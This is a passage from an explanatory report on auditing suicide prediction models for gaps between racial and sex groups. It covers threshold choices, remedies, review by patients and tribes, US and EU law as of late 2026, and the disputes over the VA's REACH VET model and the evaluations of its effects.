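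The argument for group thresholds is that they address the harm directly. If a model gives Black patients low scores because their records are thin, a lower threshold lets the health system help some of those it would have missed, without waiting years for better data. But it also causes more false alarms among other patients in the group. Coley and colleagues tested thresholds by race in the seven-system study. According to NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color*, sensitivity rose in some groups and fell in others. The researchers warned that separate thresholds could expose low-risk patients to unnecessary and potentially intrusive interventions.

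The logistic model in that study flagged 62% of White patients' visits that preceded a suicide. The next table uses the bell-curve formula to estimate roughly what it would take to reach 62% in other groups.

| Group | AUC | Share of the group's visits to flag | Flags for each visit that precedes a suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.828 | 15% | 900 |
| Black | 0.775 | 22% | 6,400 |
| Race not recorded | 0.640 | 42% | 1,200 |
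| American Indian/Alaska Native | 0.599 | 48% | 3,600 |

To reach equal sensitivity, staff would have to flag nearly half of all visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients, which is too many for a flag to be of much use as a prediction. The share is more manageable for Black patients, but each correct flag would come with about seven times as many false ones as for White patients, mainly because recorded suicides are much rarer after Black patients' visits. A health system might reasonably accept this if a false alarm leads to a friendly phone call, but if it can lead to a police visit, the harm to Black patients would be unacceptable.

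Choosing the threshold is also difficult because the figures for Black patients in the test data rest on perhaps eight deaths. A threshold that flags five of those eight patients could easily flag two or seven of the next eight who die.

### Remedies that move the problem

A change that narrows one gap can widen another, or fail on a different dataset. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, a study outside psychiatry, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An added weights and indicators for missing data to models that predict readmission of diabetes patients. The largest difference in flag rates between groups fell from 20.6 points to 12.4. But a ratio comparing the groups' error rates, where 1 means equality, worsened from 0.44 to 0.29, and the AUC fell from 0.648 to 0.640. When they repeated the method on synthetic Medicare claims, the difference in flag rates grew from 69.3 points to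 73.0.

In *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, also from outside psychiatry, reweighting by language created a gap. Sensitivity for patients who did not speak English was 0.91 times that for other patients in the original model and 1.35 times after reweighting. Reweighting by neighborhood deprivation widened the racial gap.

In depression models, too, Dang and colleagues found that fixing the gap for one attribute frequently widened the gap for another, particularly when they removed the first attribute. Adjusting the finished model's output had fewer side effects. A team that repairs a racial gap therefore has to repeat the whole audit on patients whose records were not used in the repair, and include the groups that had no problem before.

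### Not using the model

If no repair works, a health system can decide not to launch the model, or to withdraw it, but a gap alone isn't enough reason to do so. Where a flag leads only to an offer of help, switching off a suicide model would take that offer away from the patients it correctly identifies. The patients it misses would gain nothing unless staff used the freed time to find them another way. Existing screening, the usual alternative, may be worse for them too. At the Indian Health Service facility, it identified none of the patients who later died by suicide.

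Withdrawing the model makes more sense when it does more harm than good in some group. That could happen if most of the group's flags are false and some lead to coercion, or if staff take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety in a group whose cases the model nearly always misses. Withdrawal also makes sense if the model finds few people whom a questionnaire would miss. Turning the model off for only one racial group would be a poor compromise, since it would deny those patients a service because of their race.

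A health system can first take smaller steps, such as forbidding staff to use a flag as grounds for a welfare check or an involuntary evaluation, continuing to ask every patient about suicidal thoughts, or running the model without showing staff its flags while collecting more cases. All of this is easier before launch, when no clinic depends on the flags. A health system that withdraws a model after launch has to decide who will call the patients it last flagged and how staff will identify others who need a call.

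## Who should review an audit, and what does the law require?

An audit's reviewers should be people who did not build the model, and should include patients from the groups it compares, because statistics can't determine how large a gap is tolerable. The law leaves most decisions about audits to the health system. The two US federal rules most relevant to suicide models do not require anyone to test them by racial group, and one is about to lapse. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring such tests, but its duties for medical devices do not apply yet.

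### Decisions that statistics can't make

An analyst can estimate a gap between groups and its confidence interval, but choosing which groups to compare is a value judgment, because leaving a group out means accepting that the model may fail its members without anyone noticing. In the review by Mahamadou and colleagues, none of the 73 studies of fairness in health AI compared people with and without a disability. This omission is serious for psychiatry because a mental illness can itself be a disability.

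Reviewers also have to decide which harms count. When Stanford Health Care audited two models that predict death, several clinicians considered positive predictive value (PPV) the most important measure, but PPV leaves out every patient the model missed. A patient might care more about sensitivity, or about what staff do after a false alarm.

Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is just as hard. If 300 people in one group and 30 in another attempt suicide each year, a 10-point shortfall in sensitivity means the model misses 30 more people in the first group and 3 more in the second. Some reviewers would accept a wider gap in the smaller group because it affects fewer people. Others would object that each member of that group faces the same disadvantage regardless of the group's size.

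Then someone has to decide whether to use the model. Suppose existing screening catches 30% of attempts in both groups, and adding a model would raise this to 60% in Group A and 40% in Group B. The model would help both groups but create a 20-point gap where none existed. Reviewers could disagree about whether to launch it, and more data would not resolve the disagreement. A reviewer who cares most about how many people in Group B get help would launch it, while one who objects to a health system creating a new inequality might not.

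### What different reviewers know

Patients know what it is like to be flagged. Those who have been through a forced admission or a police visit, like some of the patients Yarborough and colleagues interviewed, can tell an audit team which responses to a flag they would accept and which would make them stop answering questions honestly.

Patients can also name groups that analysts overlook. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 11 of them patients, about non-psychiatric tools at Stanford. When discussing a tool that predicts hospital readmission, patients and a clinician worried that people with limited English might not understand their discharge instructions. A developer disclosed that earlier versions of the same tool had worked less well for patients with mental health problems, which no patient could have known. For a different tool, which predicts laboratory results, a clinician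 considered racial minorities and other groups but couldn't think of any inequity. An audit team that interviewed only one kind of person would have missed some of these concerns.

Families may have seen a crisis that no clinic recorded, and after a suicide they may know whether the person had looked for help elsewhere. But a parent might welcome a welfare check that the patient would dread, so relatives can't stand in for patients.

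Clinicians know what the records mean, and in two audits they changed which data were included before anyone calculated a gap. In the Stanford audit, two primary care providers appeared to have hundreds of visits on a single day. Frontline clinicians said this was probably an error, and the analysts removed those days. At the Indian Health Service facility that Haroz and colleagues studied, local physicians decided which types of visit to exclude. Their choices raised the American Indian and Alaska Native share of patients from 85% to 94%.

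Managers know how many patients the staff can call, and they can pause a model or renegotiate a contract, so a review without them may have no effect. But they may have chosen the model and have to justify its cost, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone.

### Approval by a tribal government

The strongest example of community review is the study by Haroz and colleagues, which found that one of two imported suicide models ranked risk well in an American Indian population. The White Mountain Apache Tribe's Health Advisory Board and Tribal Council approved the study, and a tribal resolution supported it. Research ethics boards at Johns Hopkins University and the Indian Health Service also approved it.

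Because the researchers used existing records, the ethics boards did not require them to ask each patient for consent. Individual patients had no say in whether their data went into the study, but their tribal government did. The tribe also had some bargaining power, since the researchers relied on its surveillance system for data on suicide deaths. Trust probably mattered too, because the tribe, the local health service and the Johns Hopkins center that led the work had a relationship of more than 40 years. A health system can't build that kind of relationship in the months before it launches a model.

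The tribe approved an analysis of past records. Using a model on current patients raises further questions that a community body should also answer, such as who sees the flags and whether police could become involved.

Most groups in an audit have no equivalent of a tribal council, so nobody can approve a model on behalf of, for example, all the Black patients in a city. A health system can consult patient organizations, churches and advocacy groups, but they may disagree with one another, and none of them can consent for people who never chose them. Their advice is still useful, as long as the health system doesn't describe it as the community's permission.

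### What an audit at Stanford cost

The Stanford audit provides a rare measure of how much work an audit takes. It covered two models that help clinicians choose patients for conversations about end-of-life care, one sold by the records company Epic and the other built at Stanford. The analysts tested them in primary care, on cancer wards and on general hospital wards. To avoid waiting a year or more for outcomes, they asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one or two years, and used "no" as a proxy for death.

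On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 27% of the patients whom clinicians expected to die. Among Hispanic patients with "other" recorded as their race, it flagged 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. The analysts thought the model had probably underestimated these patients' risk, but the two oncologists whose judgments it was compared with may have overestimated it. The analysts couldn't be certain because they had no record of who died.

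The audit took an average of 115 hours of staff time per setting, or about three weeks of full-time work for one person. Preparing and analyzing the data took 48 of those hours, and presenting the results to the people who would act on them took one hour. The analysts thought they could repeat the audit in 75 hours. From start to finish, the audit took eight to ten months, partly because the analysts had to get access to data and wait for clinicians to reply.

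An audit of a suicide model would involve different work. The analysts could skip the survey of clinicians, but they would have to obtain death records, read charts to find unrecorded attempts, and perhaps combine data from several health systems. The 115 hours at Stanford also covered a fairly small audit, with 338 patients in primary care. Even so, running an outreach program takes far more work, so the time needed for the analysis is a weak excuse for not doing an audit. The decision makers at Stanford more often saw the data as the obstacle, with eight of ten responses naming poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits and five naming lack of access to data.

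### Does review change anything?

After each Stanford presentation, the analysts surveyed the decision makers. In all ten responses, they said that the model's overall performance and its performance by group would affect the decision to use it. In nine, they said the same about calibration.

This is weak evidence that the audit changed any decisions. The survey covered what would affect a decision, not whether one had changed. The respondents were also co-authors of the audit, one of them apparently answered for two settings, and none took part as a patient. In primary care, both responses expressed excitement and trust in the model. Yet judged by the clinicians' answers, it had caught only 37% of the patients at risk, with rates of 10% for those in their sixties and 7% for those in their seventies. The respondents' reaction may have been reasonable, since 83% of the model's flags were correct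 and a small program can't see everyone. But a reviewer representing older patients might have reacted differently.

A health system could get better evidence with little extra work by asking reviewers to record whether they would launch the model, first after seeing its overall performance and again after seeing the results by group. If no reviewer ever changes their answer, either the gaps between groups are small or the review has little influence.

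The interview study by Mahamadou and colleagues did not test whether the tools worked worse for the groups that interviewees named, and it reports no change to any tool. It shows that asking people can generate good questions, but it is unknown whether the answers lead to better care.

The criticism that patient review is token is strongest here. A health system can invite two patients to a meeting after it has signed the contract, show them a slide of AUCs, and record that it consulted the community. Even a sincere process can produce an unrepresentative panel. Stanford recruited patients through its own patient and family partnership program. People with limited English or unstable housing, two of the groups those patients worried about, are probably less likely to join such a program.

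The best way to judge a review is to ask what would have happened if the reviewers had said no. The White Mountain Apache Tribe could have withheld its approval. A patient panel has comparable influence only if it meets before the contract is signed, helps set the largest acceptable gap between groups before anyone sees the results, and can delay a launch. Managers should have to respond to its recommendations in writing. The panel also needs several members from each group most at risk, because one Black patient can't represent all the others. Members need to be paid for their time, or only people who can afford to volunteer will come.

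Scrutiny can also come from outside formal panels. The US Department of Veterans Affairs removed race from its suicide prediction model amid pressure from veterans' groups and Congress.

### The law as of December 2026

| | Does it cover suicide models? | Does it require testing by group? | Does it require continued monitoring? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nondiscrimination rule (45 CFR 92.210) | Yes, where the organization receives federal health funds | Not explicitly | Only a continuing search for tools that use protected traits | In force |
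| US disclosure rule for certified records software | Only if the model comes with the software | No | No, but vendors must disclose their plans for it | Ends around January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the model is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Developers must check their data for bias | Yes | Not yet applicable to medical devices |

### The US nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to clinical software and other decision aids through the regulation *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210).

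The regulation forbids an organization from discriminating through such a tool. It also creates an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any protected trait. The *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* explains that the organization must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

Suicide prediction models fall under this rule, which covers tools including algorithms, screening tools and risk assessment tools, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. The Mental Health Research Network's model uses race, sex and age, so a hospital that runs it has all three duties. Removing race would not change that if the model still used age or sex. Only the general ban would apply to a model that used none of the protected traits, but such a model could still be biased, as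 the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was without using race.

The rule's text doesn't require a subgroup audit, a particular measure or a maximum gap, but a health system could reasonably treat an audit as the most obvious way to show that it had made an effort. According to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, HHS takes an organization's size and resources into account, so it would expect more of a large system than of a small clinic. HHS also refused to automatically protect organizations that use a tool as its maker intended, so a hospital can't defend itself just by pointing to the vendor's instructions.

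Organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025. Around that time, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described HHS's enforcement plans as unclear, after the department had reorganized and taken down some of its guidance.

Two later events have narrowed the law around the rule without repealing it. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that had extended sex discrimination to gender identity. According to the Federal Register notice (2026), 92.210 is not among the affected provisions, and the unaffected provisions remain in force. But HHS probably can't use 92.210 on the ground of gender identity against a model that works badly for transgender patients.

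The second event may matter more for racial gaps. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. Most performance gaps are of this kind, because developers don't intend failures such as a suicide model missing Black patients. HHS made the change without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

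It is unclear how much this affects Section 1557. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, an opinion piece, describes Section 1557 as one of several later laws that adopted Title VI's disparate-impact approach. HHS's announcement doesn't mention 92.210. If HHS now reads both laws the same way, an unintended gap in sensitivity between groups may no longer violate the general ban. The duties to look for tools and reduce risk would still apply, because their wording doesn't require that anyone has discriminated.

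The change also affects what a health system can do about a gap. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, so measuring performance by race remains lawful and may be prudent. Setting a different threshold for each racial group is riskier because it treats patients differently because of their race, and HHS objects to what it calls "racial balancing." A health system that wants group thresholds should get legal advice first. Better outcome data, local retraining and a lower threshold for everyone don't carry this risk.

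Skipping an audit would be a poor strategy under a rule that requires reasonable efforts, and it would not help patients. Some managers may still think it safer, because an audit creates a record of any gap between groups, which they then have to explain. Mahamadou and colleagues suggest rewarding people who find bias in a model instead of penalizing them, which would weaken the incentive to avoid audits.

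### The disclosure rule that is about to end

A separate federal rule covered what vendors had to disclose. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies the records software that most hospitals use. From January 2025, developers of certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included its inputs, training data, intended population, known risks and performance, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

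This was a duty to disclose and did not require anyone to run a particular test. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. A suicide model that a vendor bundled with its records system was covered, but one that a health system built for itself generally was not.

ONC finalized the removal of these requirements in October 2026. It had proposed cutting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, but the final version cut 14, and it still dropped the AI disclosures. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for some provisions that start on January 1, 2027. As of early December 2026, the old requirements therefore had only a few weeks left in force.

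Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* gives two of ONC's reasons for the proposal: nobody had shown that the disclosures were clinically useful, and the White House wants to deregulate AI. The first reason describes the evidence fairly, but the disclosures had been mandatory for only about a year when ONC made the proposal, which is very little time to demonstrate a benefit.

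Ending the disclosures makes the nondiscrimination rule harder to follow. A hospital still has to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses race, sex or age, but the certification program will no longer require the vendor to list the inputs. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts. For a suicide model, the contract should cover the inputs, the number of events in each group in the test data, and sensitivity for each group at the threshold the software will use. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to let the hospital export the scores, which an auditor needs to measure anything.

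### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training and testing data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. Article 13 requires the instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people. Developers must also collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use, under Article 72, and Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the system too.

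These duties come closer to requiring an audit and continued monitoring than anything in the two US rules. But the Act doesn't name the racial groups to compare, or set a maximum gap between them or a minimum number of cases. Article 10 allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but many European health systems don't record ethnicity, so a developer may have no data to compare.

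Whether a suicide prediction model counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mostly on medical device law. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess, and EU law generally requires that assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A commercial suicide prediction model would therefore probably be high-risk, but one that a hospital builds and uses only for its own patients might not be, because device law has looser rules for in-house products.

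As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028, so developers may need to confirm the date. Under either schedule, makers of suicide prediction models did not yet have these duties in December 2026. EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but doesn't specifically require them to compare racial groups.

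## What happened when the US veterans' suicide model was challenged?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) replaced the model. In 2024 a veterans' organization and a nonprofit newsroom objected that REACH VET, the VA's program for finding patients at high risk of suicide, favored White men and ignored sexual trauma. A year later the VA launched a version that leaves out race and includes sexual trauma as a risk factor. But the dispute was mostly about which risk factors the model used, and the VA's public replies in 2024 gave no figures on how well the model worked for women or for Black veterans.

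### How REACH VET selects patients

VA researchers built the first version of the model on records from 2009 to 2011, according to McCarthy. It had 381 variables. Ronald Kessler, a professor at Harvard Medical School, then cut the list to 61 with a penalized regression, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*. The VA introduced the program nationally in early 2017.

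Each month, software scores every patient who has had VA care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,700 veterans in all. A coordinator passes the names to the veterans' clinicians, who review each patient's care and contact the patient. Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, says clinicians tell veterans that the VA has identified them as at elevated risk and ask what would help. The health systems in the two pilots described earlier did not tell patients about the model.

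The threshold is relative to each facility, so a veteran needs a higher score to get a call at a facility where many patients are severely ill. If Black and White veterans tend to use different facilities, one group could get help more often than the other at the same score. The number of flags is also practically fixed, so any change to the model that adds some veterans to the list removes others.

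### The challenge and the reply

In early 2024, the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans published *Women Veterans*. According to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), the report warned that REACH VET used male veterans as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). About 1 in 3 women and 1 in 50 men tell their VA clinician they have experienced it.

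The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues, then obtained documents listing the model's 61 variables. The Markup published the investigation as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*. The model gave extra points to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male," but had no similar variable for any group of women. Being a man, especially a White man, counted for more than clinical factors that mainly affect women. The model also left out intimate partner violence, sexual orientation and gender identity, although the VA's own researchers had found that transgender veterans die by suicide at twice the rate of other veterans.

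Miller replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma among hundreds of variables and dropped it because it was not one of the strongest predictors. He said divorce and bereavement predicted suicide in men but not in women. A VA official told Government Executive that the model prioritizes only those at highest risk, while acknowledging that "being male does have a positive value." The VA also said it had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across demographic groups, but it gave no results. When the Fuller Project asked for data on the veterans the model had flagged, the VA said it would release the data only through a Freedom of Information Act request.

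### What the list of variables shows

The list proves that sex and race affected the score, but not that the model missed a larger share of women's suicides than of men's. Male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans, so a model that ignored sex would tend to score women too high and men too low. An accurate model would therefore give some extra weight to being male.

The lack of a variable for sexual trauma does not prove that the model missed survivors, because other variables can pick up the same risk. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, studied veterans who had recently used VA programs for people in jail, in court or leaving prison. The original model had no variable for legal trouble, but these veterans made up 0.8% of patients and 11.8% of those flagged, presumably because many had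 diagnoses or past suicide attempts that raised their scores. The model may have flagged survivors of sexual trauma in the same way, but confirming this would require a count of the survivors it flagged.

The VA's reply also has weaknesses. About nine in ten VA patients are men, so a factor that matters a lot for women may barely improve the model's overall fit. The finding that divorce didn't predict suicide in women could mean that the data included too few women who had died by suicide.

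Underreporting makes sexual trauma look less important than it is. Naomi Mathis of DAV raised this problem with Government Executive. Military.com's *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) notes that, according to anonymous surveys, more than two in three women are affected, about twice the share who tell a clinician. Suppose trauma doubles a woman's risk, whether or not she reports it. Half of the women with no recorded trauma would then be survivors, and the group's average risk would be 1.5 times that of women without trauma. In the records, trauma would seem to multiply risk by only 1.33 (2/1.5) instead of 2.

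The claim that the model only ranks by risk is true only if women and men with the same score have the same risk, which is calibration by sex. This can be tested, and there was reason to do so because the model's weights had been fixed since 2017. According to VA figures, the suicide rate rose by 24.1% among women veterans and 6.3% among men between 2020 and 2021. If the model was calibrated for both sexes in 2020 and the records looked the same a year later, women's scores would have become about a seventh too low relative to men's. A one-year change may be partly chance, but fairness drift could start this way.

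Some figures by sex were public. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, report that 2,852 of the 40,816 veterans flagged between March 2017 and December 2018 were women (7.0%). In 2024, women were about 9% of the people the VA served. Women have a lower suicide rate, so the gap doesn't show that the model underserved them. An auditor would need to compare the share of suicides the model had flagged among women with the share among men. Harris and colleagues point out that the developers had not reported accuracy for specific high-risk groups.

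### How accurate was the original model?

Harris and colleagues recalculated the original model's scores for five months of 2018 and counted suicides and attempts in the next 30 days. The table shows monthly averages.

| | All VA patients | Patients with legal involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,277,109 | 49,101 |
| Flagged | 6,276 (0.1%) | 739 (1.5%) |
| Suicides | 179 | 3.4 |
| Suicides among flagged patients | 3.4 | 0.6 |
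| Sensitivity, suicide | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| PPV, suicide | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Suicide attempts or deaths | 2,236 | 178 |
| Sensitivity, attempt or death | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| PPV, attempt or death | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The model missed about 98% of the suicides. With sensitivity this low, the gap between two groups would look small even if the model missed every suicide in one of them. For example, if it flagged 2% of the men who died and none of the women, the gap would be only two percentage points. Even if that gap were closed, very few of the women who die would get a call.

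The model's sensitivity is low partly because it flags so few people. Kessler told Government Executive that the VA could reach three times as many of the veterans who die by suicide, with the same effort, if it focused on recently hospitalized patients and used a different model. It is unknown whether that would help women and men equally.

Sensitivity looks much higher for veterans with legal involvement, but the figure for suicide is based on only 17 deaths over the five months, three of them among patients the model had flagged. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 43%. The model also doesn't seem to have ranked these veterans by risk any better. Flagged patients in this group died by suicide at 14 times the rate of unflagged patients, compared with 19 times among all patients. The model flagged a larger share of the group's suicides because it flagged 15 times the usual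 share of the group.

Outreach to flagged patients could have lowered these sensitivity figures, but Harris and colleagues think the effect was minimal.

The VA has enough data to publish the model's sensitivity for suicide attempts by race and sex. At 2,236 a month, its records would contain about 27,000 suicide attempts or deaths a year. American Indian and Alaska Native veterans made up 0.6% of the high-risk patients in a later VA study, and the same share of these events would be about 160 a year. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, about 140 events in each group are enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 15% from one of 5%. Comparing sensitivity for suicide deaths would take much longer, since the model flags only about 41 of the veterans who die by suicide in a year, and perhaps three of those are women.

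### REACH VET 2.0

The VA switched to REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. During development, the VA had also considered adding pregnancy, endometriosis and other conditions that affect women.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* summarizes a 2026 *BMJ Mental Health* paper on the new model. The developers used records from 2016 to 2019 for more than 7 million veterans. The model combines several prediction methods and has 650 predictors, some of which describe the area where a veteran lives.

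The laboratory's summary calls the model's performance equitable across demographic groups, but it names no measure and gives no figures for any group. The most useful evidence would be the number of suicides in each group and the share that occurred among the flagged 0.1%, with confidence intervals.

The same problem arises with a separate model. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* reports that this model is well calibrated by age, sex and race, but calibration doesn't show how many of each group's suicides would be among veterans in the top 0.1% of predicted risk.

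Removing race from the model probably moved some flags from White veterans to others, since being White had raised men's scores. The shift may have been smaller than expected because variables describing a veteran's area can carry some of the same information as race. Adding sexual trauma should have moved some flags from men to women. If women's share of the list rose from 7% to 9%, for example, about 125 more women and 125 fewer men would get outreach each month. The new variable can't help survivors who have never told a clinician about the trauma.

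The data used to build the new model end before the COVID-19 pandemic and the growth of telehealth. For most of the period they cover, the VA was also contacting the veterans whom the original model had flagged, so the new model was trained partly on outcomes that this outreach may have changed.

Retraining the model may matter more than adding the new variables. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* tested both approaches for veterans with legal involvement and found that retraining the original model on that group helped more than adding predictors related to legal trouble. Retraining raised positive predictive value by 0.7 percentage points and cut the share of missed cases by almost two percentage points, enough to reach about five more of these veterans a month. The retrained model identified more of the suicide attempts but no more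 of the deaths. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for women.

### Did a flag help veterans?

Comparing veterans before and after they were flagged would make almost any program look good. A recent suicide attempt raises a veteran's score, so many are flagged just after an attempt and are less likely to make another in the next six months, with or without help. McCarthy and colleagues therefore also compared flagged veterans with those just below the threshold and with similar veterans from before the program began. The table shows how the share with a documented suicide attempt changed from the six months before a veteran reached that level of risk to the six months after.

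| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program (2014–2015) | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| During the program (2017–2018) | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Documented attempts fell by 2 percentage points more than expected from the earlier pattern. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, a surprisingly large change given that the groups were similar in both, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Among the 40,816 flagged veterans, it would mean about 800 to 2,000 fewer people with a documented attempt. Small differences between the groups' earlier trends also remained, which weakens the comparison. However, clinicians who pay closer attention to flagged veterans may record more of their attempts, which would hide part of the benefit.

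The evaluation found no effect on suicide deaths. Of the flagged veterans with available death records, 0.28% died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25% of similar veterans before the program.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed veterans for up to two years, included people flagged through June 2021, and again found no association with suicide deaths. The relative risk was 1.18 after six months, 1.25 after one year and 0.92 after two. The interval around the two-year figure runs from 0.68 to 1.24, so the program might have done anything from cutting suicides by about a third to raising them by about a quarter. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, and they had about 266,000 observations.

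Supporters of the program have sometimes claimed more than its evaluations show. The National Institute of Mental Health, whose scientists helped develop the original model, publicized the first evaluation under the headline "Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk," which is fair for suicide attempts. David Shulkin, who ordered the rollout and later became VA secretary, told Government Executive that research had shown a real difference "in saving veterans lives," but neither evaluation supports that claim. Charles Worthington, the VA's chief AI officer, was more accurate when he told Congress in 2025 that the program had improved outpatient care and reduced suicide attempts.

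Neither evaluation reports benefits by race or sex in its main text. Dent and colleagues report that their whole sample was 81.4% White and 14.2% Black, but they don't give results for each group. They suggest that the program may work less well for men or for people who use more lethal methods, but leave this for others to test.

The first evaluation was probably too small to settle the question for women. The adjusted 5-point fall in attempts has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. For women, who made up 7% of the sample, the margin would be about 6 points, too wide to tell a 5-point benefit from none. For Black veterans, it would be about 4 points if their share was the same as in the later study. That might be narrow enough to detect an average benefit, but not to show that it was smaller than the benefit for White veterans. The VA has since collected several more years of data, so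 a new analysis of attempts could be far more precise.

Staffing is one reason to expect unequal benefits. Some coordinators told Government Executive that small teams and large caseloads made it hard to keep contacting veterans who didn't respond. If one group is more likely to use understaffed facilities, coordinators may reach fewer of its members.

### Bills since the challenge

In September 2024, Jon Tester, then chair of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would have required the VA to add risk factors "weighted for women" to REACH VET. A later version, the BRAVE Act of 2025, went to the same committee in February 2025, according to PolicySoup's *S. 609 (119th) Bill Overview*. The Military Officers Association of America included it in *These 5 Bills Would Help End 'Disparities in Care'*.

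Meanwhile, Congress encouraged the VA to keep using predictive models for suicide prevention in the fiscal 2026 funding law, which also provides $698 million for the VA's prevention programs. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the VA's 2025 inventory still listed REACH VET among its active uses of AI.

In June 2026, Senators Tina Smith and Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would require the VA and the Department of Defense to publish a study of how military sexual trauma and partner violence relate to suicide risk. The departments would then have to use the findings in the clinical assessments that staff conduct with individual patients (Office of Senator Tina Smith, *U.S. Senators Tina Smith, Marsha Blackburn Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The study could test the VA's original argument that sexual trauma adds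 little to prediction, especially if it reports results for women and men separately.

The BRAVE Act's provision on REACH VET is about the model's inputs. The VA could probably satisfy it with the variables it added in 2025, without publishing how many of the women who die by suicide the new model flags.
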